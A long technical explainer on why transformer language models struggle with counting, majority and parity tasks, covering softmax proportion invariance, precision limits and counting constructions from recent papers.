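# Why Transformers Struggle with Counting and Frequency Tasks

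## Counting tasks and how a transformer reads a sequence

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for every position in it. Nearly all current language models are transformers. They are good at finding one relevant item in a long text but less reliable when the answer depends on how often something occurs, especially if the occurrences are scattered and the model has to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Researchers mostly study this weakness on toy sequences, where they can work out exactly what the network would have to compute.

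*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) uses the sequence "a a b b a c c d a". A model could be asked how many a's it contains (four), which letter is most common (a, ahead of b and c with two each), or whether a's are a majority (no, because four out of nine is one short). Each letter here is one token, the unit that a transformer reads. In ordinary text, a token is often a word or a piece of a word.

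### The tasks

The literature has turned such questions into a handful of standard tasks.

| Task | Required output | Output for a a b b a c c d a |
|---|---|---|
| Query count | how often a given token, here the last one, occurs in the sequence | 4 |
| Most frequent element | the count of the commonest token | 4 |
| Histogram | at every position, how often that position's token occurs | 4 4 2 2 4 2 2 1 4 |
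| Majority | 1 if more than half of the tokens are a's, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Parity | 1 if the number of a's is odd, otherwise 0 | 0 |

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the sequence and $c_z$ the number of positions that hold token $z$. The query count is $c_{x_n}$, which is at least 1 because the query $x_n$ is part of the sequence. The most frequent element, despite its name, is the largest count, $\max_z c_z$, and not the token with that count. *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) uses the histogram task as its test case, which amounts to a query count at every position.

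Majority and parity are usually posed on strings of 0s and 1s. Writing a as 1 and every other letter as 0 turns the example into 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (Zhu and Chiang, 2026) defines majority only for odd $n$, so that ties cannot arise. The output is 1 when the sum reaches $(n+1)/2$, which is 5 in this example. The majority output depends only on which side of the halfway mark the count falls, and the parity output only on whether the count is odd, so neither task requires the count itself as an output.

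Changing the d to an a makes five a's and changes all five outputs in the table. Retrieval differs from counting because one matching token is enough to determine the answer. Zhu and Chiang's retrieval task, INDEX, requires the symbol at a stated position. If the position is 8, the answer is d, whatever the other eight letters are. Repetition also does no harm in retrieval. If a document states a password twice, either copy will do, and so will any blend of the two. In counting, missing one of the original four a's gives 3, and counting one twice gives 5. Every occurrence has to contribute once, by the same amount wherever it stands, and everything else has to contribute nothing.

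Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) criticize tests of long inputs for tending to measure retrieval. Their benchmark, *Oolong*, includes questions such as which label is most frequent in a long list of examples, and some of its questions require every line of the input. Most of the models they tested scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. The models could label single examples well enough, so the bottleneck was picking out and combining the information. A smaller comparison in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows a much smaller gap between retrieving information and combining it. Retrieval of four planted strings succeeded in all 30 trials at each of four context lengths, from about 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, while finding the most frequent words succeeded in 29 of 30 trials at the shortest length and 27 at the longest. Three misses in 30 could easily be chance. Following a variable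 through six successive updates, each dependent on the one before, was harder than finding frequent words, with correct trials falling from 30 to 10 over the same range.

### One layer, step by step

The context length $n$ is the number of tokens in the input, the vocabulary size $m$ is the number of different tokens that can occur, and the embedding dimension $d$ is the length of the vector that represents each token. The example has $n = 9$ and $m = 4$. If $d = 4$ as well, each letter can have its own coordinate, so a is (1, 0, 0, 0), b is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. Real language models cannot give each token its own coordinate because their vocabularies have far more tokens than their embeddings have dimensions.

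The network first looks up the vector, or embedding, of every token, which gives nine vectors. From each vector $x_i$ it then computes three more by multiplying with learned matrices: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query at one position and the key at another together determine how much the first position draws from the second; the value is what it draws. In symbols, position $i$ gives position $j$ the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ and ends up with the output $z_i$:

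$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}\right)}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j .$$

The quantity $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$ is the score. The exponentials and the division together form the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. So softmax attention is a weighted average over positions.

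Suppose the query and key matrices double each embedding and the value matrix leaves it unchanged. The last a, at position 9, then has a score of $4/\sqrt{4} = 2$ with each a and 0 with each other letter. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$, the denominator is $4 \times 7.39 + 5 \approx 34.6$. Each a receives a weight of about 0.21 and each other letter about 0.03, so the weighted average is roughly (0.86, 0.06, 0.06, 0.03). The four a's appear in this average as a share of the total attention weight rather than as a count, which causes much of the trouble with counting.

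The network adds this output to the vector already at position 9, giving (1.86, 0.06, 0.06, 0.03). This running vector is called the residual stream. Every later block also adds to it, so it keeps the identity of the query token along with the information attention has added. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the stream. It processes each position separately with the same weights, so only attention moves information between positions. In a one-layer model, the MLP has to turn 1.86 and the other entries into something from which the output stage can produce a 4.

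That output stage is either a classifier, which scores every possible answer and picks the highest-scoring one, or a regression read-out, which computes a single number that is then rounded. Full-size models stack many layers, run several attention heads in parallel in each layer, and rescale the vectors between blocks. Some designs also put the same start token in front of every sequence.

The normalization that turns a count into a share works well for retrieval. If exactly one among $n$ tokens matches the query, with score $T$ against 0 for the rest, its weight is $e^T/(e^T + n - 1)$. With nine tokens, that is 0.48 at $T = 2$ and 0.98 at $T = 6$, where the output is almost a copy of the value at the matching position. Keeping the weight at 0.9 requires a score of about 4.3 for nine tokens and 11.4 for ten thousand, so the required score grows only with the logarithm of the length. Yehudai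 and colleagues therefore argue that a transformer of fixed size can, in theory, retrieve a single matching token (the "needle in a haystack" task) whatever the context length or vocabulary size, and that counting is strictly harder.

### Order and position

The attention formula does not use token positions. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) shows that shuffling the input shuffles the outputs in the same way but leaves them otherwise unchanged. This would not harm counting alone, because the number of a's does not depend on their order. But language does depend on order, and transformers that process language get information about it from two sources.

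The causal mask lets a position attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Language models need it because they learn by predicting the next token, and a position with access to later tokens could simply copy the answer. With the mask, the sums in the formula run up to $i$ instead of $n$. The third a, at position 5, can attend to only three a's, so the nine positions can give at best the running count 1 2 1 2 3 1 2 1 4. Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, train models on this running version, which they call selective counting. A masked model cannot compute the full histogram count at any position whose token appears again later, and Behrens and colleagues use attention without a mask. Query count avoids this limitation because the query comes last and can attend to the whole sequence.

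The other source is a positional encoding, and four arrangements matter for counting:

- Learned absolute positions. The model stores one trained vector for each position and adds it to the token's embedding. GPT-2 and GPT-3 work this way. The table has a maximum length, and a position that never occurred in training has no useful vector.
- RoPE, short for rotary position embedding. The model rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. In the product of the two the absolute angles cancel, and the score depends on the tokens and on the distance between them. Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Goes Blind*, describe it as today's default.
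- ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases. The model subtracts from each score a penalty proportional to the distance between the two tokens, with a different slope for each head, so that nearby tokens start with an advantage. BLOOM and MPT, two families of open models, use it.
- NoPE, or no positional encoding. The model gets no explicit positions at all. By Li's account the attention layers of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model of 2026, take this route and leave word order to recurrent layers elsewhere in the network.

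*RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026) lists several studies in which masked transformers with no positional encoding (NoPE) still worked out the order of tokens. They probably inferred it from the mask, since position 5 can attend to five tokens and position 6 to six. Chang and Bisk point out that a token would have to count its predecessors to get its position this way, and it is unclear whether transformers can count. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) compared five approaches and found that the choice of encoding affects accuracy on longer inputs.

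### Existence, training and new inputs

"Can transformers count?" combines three questions, and a yes to one is little evidence of a yes to the next. The first is whether some setting of the weights solves the task. The second is whether training finds such a setting. The third is whether the trained network still answers correctly on inputs that differ systematically from its training data, such as longer inputs or inputs with larger counts.

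Proofs mostly address whether suitable weights exist. Researchers either write down weights by hand and show that they work, or show that no weights of a certain size could. In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) note that their bounds for a one-head model establish which parameters exist, not that training finds them.

Parity shows how wide that gap can be. Zhu and Chiang recount that in 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a transformer that computes parity exactly, but that standard training failed on the task. In Zhu and Chiang's own one-layer model, no such solution exists once the string is longer than the MLP's hidden width plus one. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained a four-layer transformer on parity with 65,536 examples of length 8, although only 256 binary strings of that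 length exist. Accuracy on the training examples still stayed between 49.7% and 59.1% across five runs, where guessing gives 50%. The models failed to fit even their training data, so poor generalization doesn't explain the result.

The same network learned majority but not parity. Altabaa and colleagues suspect the reason is sensitivity, an idea they take from Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin. A task's average sensitivity is the number of symbols that would each change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over random inputs. For parity, every flip changes the answer, so the average sensitivity is $n$. For majority, a flip matters only when the string is nearly balanced, and the average sensitivity grows like $\sqrt{n}$. Hahn and Rofin proved that the solutions to highly sensitive tasks lie in sharp, isolated spots in the space of weights, which training by small steps is unlikely to reach.

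Success in training doesn't guarantee success on longer inputs either, and here the contrast between retrieval and counting is less clear than the theory suggests. Zhu and Chiang's one-layer model learned INDEX on lengths up to 51. At ten times that length, its accuracy averaged about 60%, not far above the 50% expected by chance, while a similar model for majority kept 83%. In Altabaa and colleagues' experiments, majority generalized from training lengths of at most 32 to length 256. Their test was more lenient, though, because a task passes if any one of 27 architectures succeeds in any one of five runs, whereas Zhu and Chiang average over 20 runs. None of the five pretrained language models that Altabaa and colleagues tried solved majority at length 128 when it had to answer immediately, though GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at that length when it could reason first.

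A model can also score well on a test and still fail on unusual counts. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained restricted transformers that can be extracted as readable Python code. One of their histogram programs scored 100% on its sampled test set, yet when given seven copies of the symbol 4, it returned six at every position. The code showed that the program had counted seven correctly, but its classifier had no label for seven because no training example had required that answer. After the team added examples with counts of six and seven and retrained five models, all five answered correctly on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven values drawn from six symbols.

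## Attention averages, so it keeps proportions and loses totals

In the worked example, the four a's in "a a b b a c c d a" together received 0.86 of the last position's attention weight. Writing the sequence twice gives the last position eight a's to attend to, but each gets a weight of 0.107 instead of 0.214, so together they still receive 0.86. The combined weights for b, c and d also stay the same, so the weighted average doesn't change even though every count has doubled.

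### The duplication argument

A network with no positional encoding and no causal mask never recovers from this, however many layers it has. Take the strings 10 and 1100, and suppose the network has to give the number of 1s. In a string with $n_0$ zeros and $n_1$ ones, attention gives every position that holds a 1 the output

$$z_1 = \frac{n_0\, e^{s_{10}}\, v_0 + n_1\, e^{s_{11}}\, v_1}{n_0\, e^{s_{10}} + n_1\, e^{s_{11}}},$$

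where $s_{10}$ and $s_{11}$ are the scores that a query from a 1 gives to a 0 and to a 1, and $v_0$ and $v_1$ are the two values. Going from 10 to 1100 doubles both $n_0$ and $n_1$, and the factor of 2 cancels. So both 1s in 1100 receive exactly what the single 1 in 10 receives, and the same formula with the roles exchanged covers the 0s. The residual stream then adds the same embedding in both cases, and the MLP, which handles each position separately, turns equal vectors into equal vectors. The second layer therefore starts where the first did, with two kinds of vector in equal proportions, and the argument repeats up to the output. The network gives one answer for both strings. The right answers are 1 and 2, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

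*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) is an early paper to state this. It calls the property proportion invariance, meaning that two strings produce the same output whenever each symbol makes up the same fraction of both. The proof works for any rule that converts each score into a non-negative number and divides by the sum, not only for softmax. They show that a network with this property cannot tell whether the number of a's is even, since ab and aabb have the same proportions but different parities. It can still tell whether a string has more a's than b's, because that depends only on proportions. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) gave the version with 10 and 1100 in *Transformers need glasses!*, where they wanted to explain why large language models miscount.

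Those language models do have a causal mask, though, so the argument doesn't hold for them. Suppose each position in the first layer averages everything it can attend to with equal weights, which gives the share of 1s up to that point. For 10 the shares are 1 and 1/2. For 1100 they are 1, 1, 2/3 and 1/2. The last position has 1/2 in both cases, so one masked layer is not enough to tell the strings apart. A second layer that averages these shares can, because it gets 0.75 for 10 and 0.79 for 1100.

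Barbero and colleagues accept that masks and positional encodings remove the strict impossibility, but object that both make the result depend on token order, even though a count doesn't depend on it. The model then has to learn that all orderings of the same tokens have the same count, and the number of orderings grows factorially with length. This gives a reason to expect difficulty in training, which is a much weaker claim than the theorem.

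### Getting the total back

The duplication argument fails if a single start token is added to the front of the sequence, even without any information about order. If one attention head gives all $n+1$ tokens the same weight, a symbol that occurs $c$ times has a share of $c/(n+1)$ and the start token has a share of $1/(n+1)$, so the ratio of the two is $c$. In the nine-letter example, the shares are 4/10 for a and 1/10 for the start token. Doubling the letters changes them to 8/19 and 1/19, because the start token is not doubled.

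An MLP of the usual kind cannot divide one number by another exactly, but it doesn't have to. Write $u = c/(n+1)$ and $t = 1/(n+1)$, and let the output stage give each possible answer $j$ the score

$$2j\,u - j^2\,t \;=\; \frac{c^2 - (c-j)^2}{n+1}.$$

This is a weighted sum of $u$ and $t$ with fixed weights, and it is highest at $j = c$. So a linear classifier can recover the exact count from the two shares at any length, as long as it has a label for that count.

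*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) uses the same pair of numbers in the first step of the parity construction mentioned earlier. The extra token is the classification token, and the network gives its answer at that token's position. Setting all queries and keys to zero makes the attention weights equal, and the head stores the share of 1s in one coordinate and the share of the classification token in another.

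The count can also be recovered from the sequence length. If every sequence has exactly $n$ tokens, a share of $c/n$ always corresponds to a count of $c$, and fixed weights can rescale it. If lengths vary, a positional encoding that contains $1/n$ provides the information needed to rescale the share. Constructions that concentrate attention on the matching tokens, covered in the next section, need a similar reference point.

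### What the recovery costs

In the classifier above, the correct answer scores only $1/(n+1)$ higher than its neighbours. Keeping that lead the same at 999 tokens as at nine would require output weights a hundred times as large. The arithmetic must also be precise enough to represent the difference.

Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 256 but not 257, because between 256 and 512 it has only the even numbers. Shares are rounded too. Between 0.5 and 1 the format has steps of 1/256, or about 0.004, but in a sequence of a thousand tokens the shares for neighbouring counts differ by only 0.001, so about four counts in a row are stored as the same share. Smaller shares have finer steps because the format keeps relative accuracy, so 3 in 10,000 and 4 in 10,000 remain distinct. But if the network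 adds either one to a coordinate that already holds 1, the result rounds back to 1, because the next number the format can represent is about 1.008.

Recovering a total from two rounded shares is even more sensitive to rounding. Each share can be off by up to 0.4%, so their ratio can be off by up to 0.8%, which in the worst case can give the wrong whole number once the count reaches about 64. A real model may be able to count higher, because hardware often computes sums at higher precision and rounds only the result, and a network can spread a count over many coordinates instead of keeping it in one.

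Barbero and colleagues prove a general result along these lines, which they call representational collapse. They compare a sequence of $n$ tokens with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token, such as a row of 1s and a row with one more 1. They assume that all token vectors stay within a fixed bound and that the influence of positional encodings fades to zero with distance. Under these assumptions, the difference between the two sequences' final vectors at the last position shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The extra token's attention weight shrinks to zero, and so does the total change it causes in the other weights. The residual stream doesn't separate the vectors either, because it adds the same token to both. In exact arithmetic the two vectors may still differ, but with rounding they eventually become identical, and the model then has to give the same answer for two different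 counts.

The theorem does not give the length at which this happens, so the authors measured it in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. With rows of 1s, the difference between the two final-layer vectors fell close to the limit of machine precision at about 50 digits. With random digits, it shrank more slowly. When a prompt asked the model to copy a row of 1s, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

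How much this explains depends on the text, because the proof relies on repetition and ordinary documents rarely consist of one token repeated fifty times. The proof also relies on the assumption about positional encodings, which fails in an example from the same paper. If the scores alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 in one sequence and 0, 1, 0, 1 in the other, the total difference between the two sets of weights stays at about 0.92 at every length.

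Their second result, over-squashing, bounds how much a change in one input token can affect the final vector. The bound is a sum over all routes information can take from that token to the last position, each weighted by the attention along the way. In the nine-letter example, with a causal mask and two attention layers, the first a has nine routes to the end and the last a has one. A count needs the same contribution from each a, so the attention weights would have to offset this difference exactly. The derivation treats attention weights as independent of the input, replaces layer normalization with a constant, and gives only an upper limit on influence. It shows why a masked network doesn't automatically give each a an equal contribution, but it doesn't show that equal contributions are impossible.

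The authors' tests of Gemini 1.5, then one of Google's leading models, only partly support this explanation. When asked for the last digit of a long row of 1s that ended in a single 0, the model began to answer 1 at around 300 digits. A hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1 helped considerably, which suggests that rounding had not erased the 0 everywhere in the network. When the model had to count or add up 1s, its errors grew quickly with length, and its most common answer by far was 100. The authors take this as a sign that it was making rough estimates instead of counting. We would not expect collapsing vectors to produce a preference for round numbers.

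### Frequencies inside trained networks

*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022) gives the clearest example of a trained network that represents frequencies when it needs counts. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained 20,910 networks of several types on 15 tasks, with sequences of up to 40 tokens, and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. In one task, Cycle Navigation, each token is an instruction to stay, step forward or step back on a ring of five places, and the network has to give the final place. The answer is the number of forward steps minus the number of backward steps, modulo 5. The best transformer scored 61.9%, but the average over training runs was only 33.9%, and guessing gives 20%.

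In a five-layer transformer that scored 61.9%, several first-layer heads gave every token of a given kind the same weight, so each head's output was proportional to how often that kind occurred. Because softmax divides by the length, these outputs represented frequencies rather than counts. At length 20, the final-layer activations formed five distinct clusters, one for each place on the ring. In longer sequences, the clusters kept their arrangement but drifted towards the centre and overlapped, so the output layer could no longer separate them.

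Every input in this experiment ended with one empty token, which the network used to produce its answer. So the duplication argument does not apply, and the total was recoverable in principle. The network went wrong because its read-out fitted the spacing found in short sequences, and that spacing shrinks as sequences get longer.

The top score in the same study was higher on Bucket Sort, a task that sounds harder. The network receives a string over five symbols and returns it in sorted order, and the best transformer reached 91.9%. Sorting depends on each symbol's share of the string, which attention provides. For example, the symbol halfway along the output is the one whose cumulative share covers the one-half mark. That may be why the best transformer did well, although the average run reached only 35.7%.

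Ouellette, Pfister and Jud (2023), in *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers*, took the opposite approach and removed the operations they suspected of causing the problem. Their inputs were grids of coloured cells. For each cell, the network had to return the number of cells in the grid with the same colour, or 0 if the cell had the background colour. This is the histogram task with ten symbols. They trained one-layer networks on grids from 1×1 to 6×6 and tested them on larger ones.

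Besides softmax, they suspected layer normalization, which rescales vectors between blocks and, like softmax, discards absolute size. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate.

| Network | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 | 12×12 | 20×20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.5% | 25.1% | 25.4% | 27.4% | 30.8% |
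| No softmax, no layer normalization | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No softmax, normalization after attention only | 99.97% | 98.5% | 80.9% | 46.0% | 33.8% |
| No softmax, normalization after the MLP only | 97.5% | 75.5% | 40.5% | 28.0% | 34.1% |

The network without either operation also kept perfect accuracy on 100×100 grids. Each cell gave an attention weight of about 0.23 to every cell of its own colour and about 0 to the rest, so the weights summed to about 0.23 times the count, and the next layer only had to divide by a constant. With softmax, each of the $N$ matching cells would get a weight of $1/N$, and the sum would be 1 for any $N$.

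The two networks in the lower rows could count on grids of the training size but got gradually worse as the grids grew. Ouellette and colleagues trace this to the division by the standard deviation. To get a 7 through the normalization, the preceding layer has to produce a vector whose spread cancels the learned scale. On 12×12 grids, the spread was close to 0.001 for most correct predictions and larger for wrong ones. They found the same weakness in a task that involved no counting. A small network had to return its own input, five numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 in training and between −1 and 1 in the test. Its mean squared error on the test was 0.00008 without layer normalization and 0.11 with it.

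The evidence against layer normalization is good, since the last three rows differ in nothing else. The evidence against softmax is weaker, because no experiment removed softmax alone, and the three successful networks also had a single linear layer where the standard one had a two-layer MLP. The conclusion that standard transformers are architecturally unable to learn counting in a generalizable way is also too strong. It assumes that all the weight falls on matching cells. If some fixed token also receives weight, the weights on the matching cells no longer sum to 1 for every $N$. Layer normalization doesn't necessarily prevent counting either, because dividing a whole vector by one number leaves the ratios between its entries unchanged. Chiang and Cholak store every quantity together with its negative, so that the mean is always zero and the normalization only rescales. This preserves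 a count stored as a ratio to the start token's share, but not one stored as a size, like the 0.23 per cell here.

### Majority and parity

Because attention preserves proportions, tasks that depend only on proportions should be easy. The simplest is majority, which asks whether more than half of the input bits are 1s. One head with equal weights computes the proportion of 1s, and the output stage checks whether it exceeds one half. The network needs no start token or positional information.

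Averaging is also what lets attention keep proportions, which are lost along with totals when a head picks out only one position. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, studied hard attention, in which a head copies the value at the highest-scoring position and ignores the rest. He proved that for any such network, one can fix a small fraction of the input symbols so that every head attends to them. The output then depends on at most a constant number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is. Such a network therefore can't compute parity on sufficiently long strings, since flipping an ignored symbol changes the right answer but not the output. It can't compute majority either, because with a tenth of the symbols fixed, the rest can still decide the majority either way.

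Hahn's result for softmax attention is weaker. Chiang and Cholak explain that changing one symbol can change the output by at most an amount proportional to $1/n$, provided the functions between the attention layers are suitably smooth. Since changing one symbol can flip a string's parity, the outputs for odd and even strings must get closer as $n$ grows. The network's predicted probability approaches one half for both, although it may still classify every string correctly by a tiny margin.

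Their construction does exactly that, with two layers, two heads and nine-dimensional vectors. Let $k$ be the number of 1s and $n$ the length including the classification token. After the first attention layer every position $i$ holds $k/n$, $1/n$ and, from its positional encoding, $i/n$. The MLP combines them into

$$\frac{\max(0, k-i-1) - 2\max(0, k-i) + \max(0, k-i+1)}{n},$$

which equals $1/n$ at position $k$ and 0 everywhere else. The network has marked the position whose number is the count. In the second layer one head favours odd positions and the other even ones, and the difference between them reveals on which kind the mark lies. For even $n$ the final score is $\pm 2\tanh(c)/n^2$, where $c$ sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. With $n = 100$ and $c = 1$ the score is about 0.00015, and the network assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.50004. The authors implemented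 the construction and found it correct on all the strings they tried, at lengths up to 1,000.

Layer normalization was harmful in the grid experiments but helps here. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that keeps only the score $s$, its negative and zeros. Normalizing this vector scales it to the same size whether $s$ is 0.1 or 0.0001, so the network's confidence can be made arbitrarily high. Hahn's bound does not apply because the normalization is not smooth near zero. In practice, software adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the confidence decline with length again.

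None of this makes parity learnable. Delétang and colleagues failed to train a transformer on it, as others had in the attempts described earlier. Their best transformer scored 52.0%, where chance is 50%. Networks of up to 25 layers, trained for up to ten million steps, did no better.

The $1/n$ bound cannot fully explain why parity is hard, because it applies equally to the much simpler task of checking whether a string starts with a 1. One symbol decides the answer there too, and Chiang and Cholak found that trained transformers could have difficulty on longer strings, but multiplying the attention scores by $\log n$ fixed the problem. Parity differs in having high average sensitivity, which, as described earlier, Hahn and Rofin link to trouble in training. In a random string of 101 symbols, the number of 1s is typically about five away from half, so a slightly inaccurate estimate of their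 share usually still gives the right majority, whereas miscounting by one always gives the wrong parity.

### Conditions beyond proportions

Many rules between majority and parity compare counts in more complex ways. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers can represent every condition built from polynomial inequalities in the counts, even without positional encodings or a mask. One example is the language $L_2$, the set of strings of a's and b's where the number of b's is at most the square of the number of a's.

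This is consistent with the duplication argument because their definition of a transformer adds an end marker to every string exactly once, and the marker serves the same purpose as the start token above. It is needed because two strings with the same proportions can differ in whether they belong to $L_2$. The string abb has one a and two b's and is not in $L_2$, since 2 is more than 1. Written twice, it has two a's and four b's and is in $L_2$, since 4 is at most 4.

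The construction multiplies by averaging. Suppose every position holds the same number $y$ between 0 and 1. A single MLP unit computes $\max(0,\, y - (1-u))$, where $u$ is 1 for an a and 0 otherwise, so it keeps $y$ at the a's and outputs 0 elsewhere. If there are $x_a$ a's, averaging over all $n+1$ positions then gives $y \cdot x_a/(n+1)$. Starting from $y = x_a/(n+1)$, this step produces $x_a^2/(n+1)^2$. To put the number of b's over the same denominator, the network multiplies the share of b's by the share of the end marker, $1/(n+1)$, which gives $x_b/(n+1)^2$. For abb, the network compares 1/16 with 2/16 and rejects. For the doubled string, it compares 4/49 with 4/49 and accepts.

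Each multiplication takes one attention layer, so a polynomial of degree $\ell$ needs at most $\ell$ layers. This type of network, which spreads attention equally over the top-scoring positions and has no positional encodings, still cannot compute parity. This is because a polynomial in one variable changes sign only finitely often, while parity alternates forever. In Chiang and Cholak's construction, the alternation came from the positional encoding, which marked odd and even positions.

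Sälzer and colleagues also trained networks on the languages $L_k$, where the number of b's is at most the $k$-th power of the number of a's, for $k$ from 1 to 5. They used 500,000 strings of up to 500 letters, half of them in the language, and networks of one to five layers without positional encodings. Accuracy on new strings of the same lengths was 99% for all five languages. On strings of 501 to 1,000 letters, it was 94% to 97%.

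These figures support the theorem less strongly than they seem to. The training description mentions no end marker, and without one no network of this kind could get $L_2$ right on both abb and abbabb. The test is also lenient for large $k$. In $L_5$, any string of up to 1,000 letters with at least four a's belongs to the language, because $4^5 = 1{,}024$. A network could therefore score well by using the share of a's to check that they are not very rare. Testing strings close to the boundary would show whether the networks had learned the power or a rough substitute for it.

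### What "cannot count" means

The strict impossibility result applies to networks that have no information about order and no token that occurs a fixed number of times. Hardly any language model fits that description, because a causal mask is enough to rule a model out, and many models also have a start token. So neither the duplication argument nor the 256 limit of bfloat16 explains why a chatbot miscounts the items in a list of thirty.

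The failure on parity does not extend to counting in general. "There are exactly seven a's" is a polynomial condition, so for any fixed maximum count, there are weights that give the right answer at every input length in exact arithmetic. In practice, rounding limits the lengths at which such a solution works. In the networks that researchers have examined internally, training tends to produce a read-out tuned to the proportions typical of the training lengths.

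## Two ways a small transformer can count

To count the a's in "a a b b a c c d a", a one-layer transformer has to separate the a's from the other letters and add them up. Yehudai and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In the Histogram solution, attention pools all the letters and the MLP separates out the a's. In CountAttend, attention picks out the a's and the MLP computes how many there were.

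### Pooling all tokens

If each letter again has its own coordinate and the query and key matrices are zero, each of the nine tokens gets a weight of 1/9. The attention output is then (0.44, 0.22, 0.22, 0.11), which is each letter's share of the tokens. The residual stream at the position of the query a already holds (1, 0, 0, 0), so the sum is (1.44, 0.22, 0.22, 0.11).

The MLP needs one hidden unit per letter. Each unit subtracts 1 from its letter's coordinate and sets a negative result to zero. Since no share exceeds 1, every unit outputs zero except the one for the query letter, whose coordinate had the extra 1. The output is (0.44, 0, 0, 0), and multiplying by nine gives 4. At position 8, where the letter is d, the same units output (0, 0, 0, 0.11), which gives 1. The number of hidden units grows with the vocabulary but not with the length of the sequence.

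The method has two requirements. First, the embeddings must barely overlap. If the vector for b had a component of 0.1 along a, every b would count as a tenth of an a. Rounding removes the error from two b's but not from six, so an overlap that is harmless in a short sequence can make the count wrong in a long one.

The other is the factor of nine. Yehudai and colleagues write the attention output as a vector of counts, but softmax returns shares, so the network needs a fixed length or a reference such as a start token to recover the counts. Shaffy and colleagues avoid dividing by the length by adding one token that takes nearly all the attention. The total weight then hardly changes as the sequence gets longer, and each "a" contributes almost the same amount at every length. For sequences of up to 100 tokens, giving the extra token 20,000 times the weight of any other is enough, but the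 output weights then have to multiply the result by 20,000.

### Attending only to matches

In CountAttend, the query and key matrices give a high score $T$ to each token equal to the query and a low score, here 0, to every other token. With $T = 4$, each match contributes $e^4 \approx 54.6$ to the softmax denominator and each other letter contributes 1, for a total of $4 \times 54.6 + 5 \approx 223$. Each *a* therefore gets a weight of 0.244 and each other letter 0.004. As $T$ grows, the weight of each of $c$ matches approaches $1/c$.

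The combined weight of the matches is close to 1 for any $c$, so the network has to isolate the weight of a single token. Yehudai and colleagues use a positional encoding with one coordinate that is 1 at the last position and 0 everywhere else. After averaging, this coordinate holds the query token's attention weight on itself, 0.244. The MLP computes the reciprocal, 4.09, which rounds to 4.

Attention has to be sharp for this to work. In the worked example from the first section the matching score was 2 and each a got a weight of 0.214. Inverting that gives 4.68, which rounds to 5. With orthogonal embeddings the inverted weight is

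$$c + (n-c)\,e^{-T},$$

so each non-matching token adds a little to the count. Yehudai and colleagues show that $T \ge \ln(2n)$ keeps the excess below one half. That is 2.9 for nine tokens and 7.6 for a thousand. If the dot product between two different embeddings can reach $J$, the requirement becomes $\ln(2n)/(1-J)$, so it doubles at $J = 0.5$. A higher score can thus make up for overlapping embeddings, which is why CountAttend still works when the vocabulary is larger than the embedding dimension.

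### How hard the inversion is

CountAttend has difficulty with frequent tokens because its attention weights get closer together as the count rises. The values 1/9 and 1/10 differ by 0.011, but 1/99 and 1/100 differ by only 0.0001. With pooling, neighbouring counts in a sequence of 100 tokens are always 0.01 apart. CountAttend has the advantage for rare tokens in long sequences. If attention is sharp enough, three occurrences among 10,000 tokens give a weight of 0.33, while pooling gives 0.0003.

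Yehudai and colleagues build the inverting MLP as a staircase function. Four hidden units produce each step, which outputs $k$ when the input lies between $1/(k+\tfrac12)$ and $1/(k-\tfrac12)$. The weight 0.244 lies between 0.222 and 0.286, the bounds for $k=4$, so the output is 4. Counting up to 100 takes 400 hidden units.

They also state a lower bound: any ReLU network that approximates $1/x$ well enough to tell counts up to $n$ apart needs a width proportional to $n$. The idea behind the proof is sound. A network with one hidden layer draws a chain of straight segments, the curve $1/x$ bends, and so each segment can cover only a limited stretch of it. But the proof assumes that no segment can cover more than a few counts, and this is false for large ones. A line through the correct values for 97 and 100 is off by only 0.02 at 98, which rounding removes. In general, a line through the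 points for counts $a$ and $b$ overshoots at a count $j$ between them by

$$\frac{(j-a)(b-j)}{j}.$$

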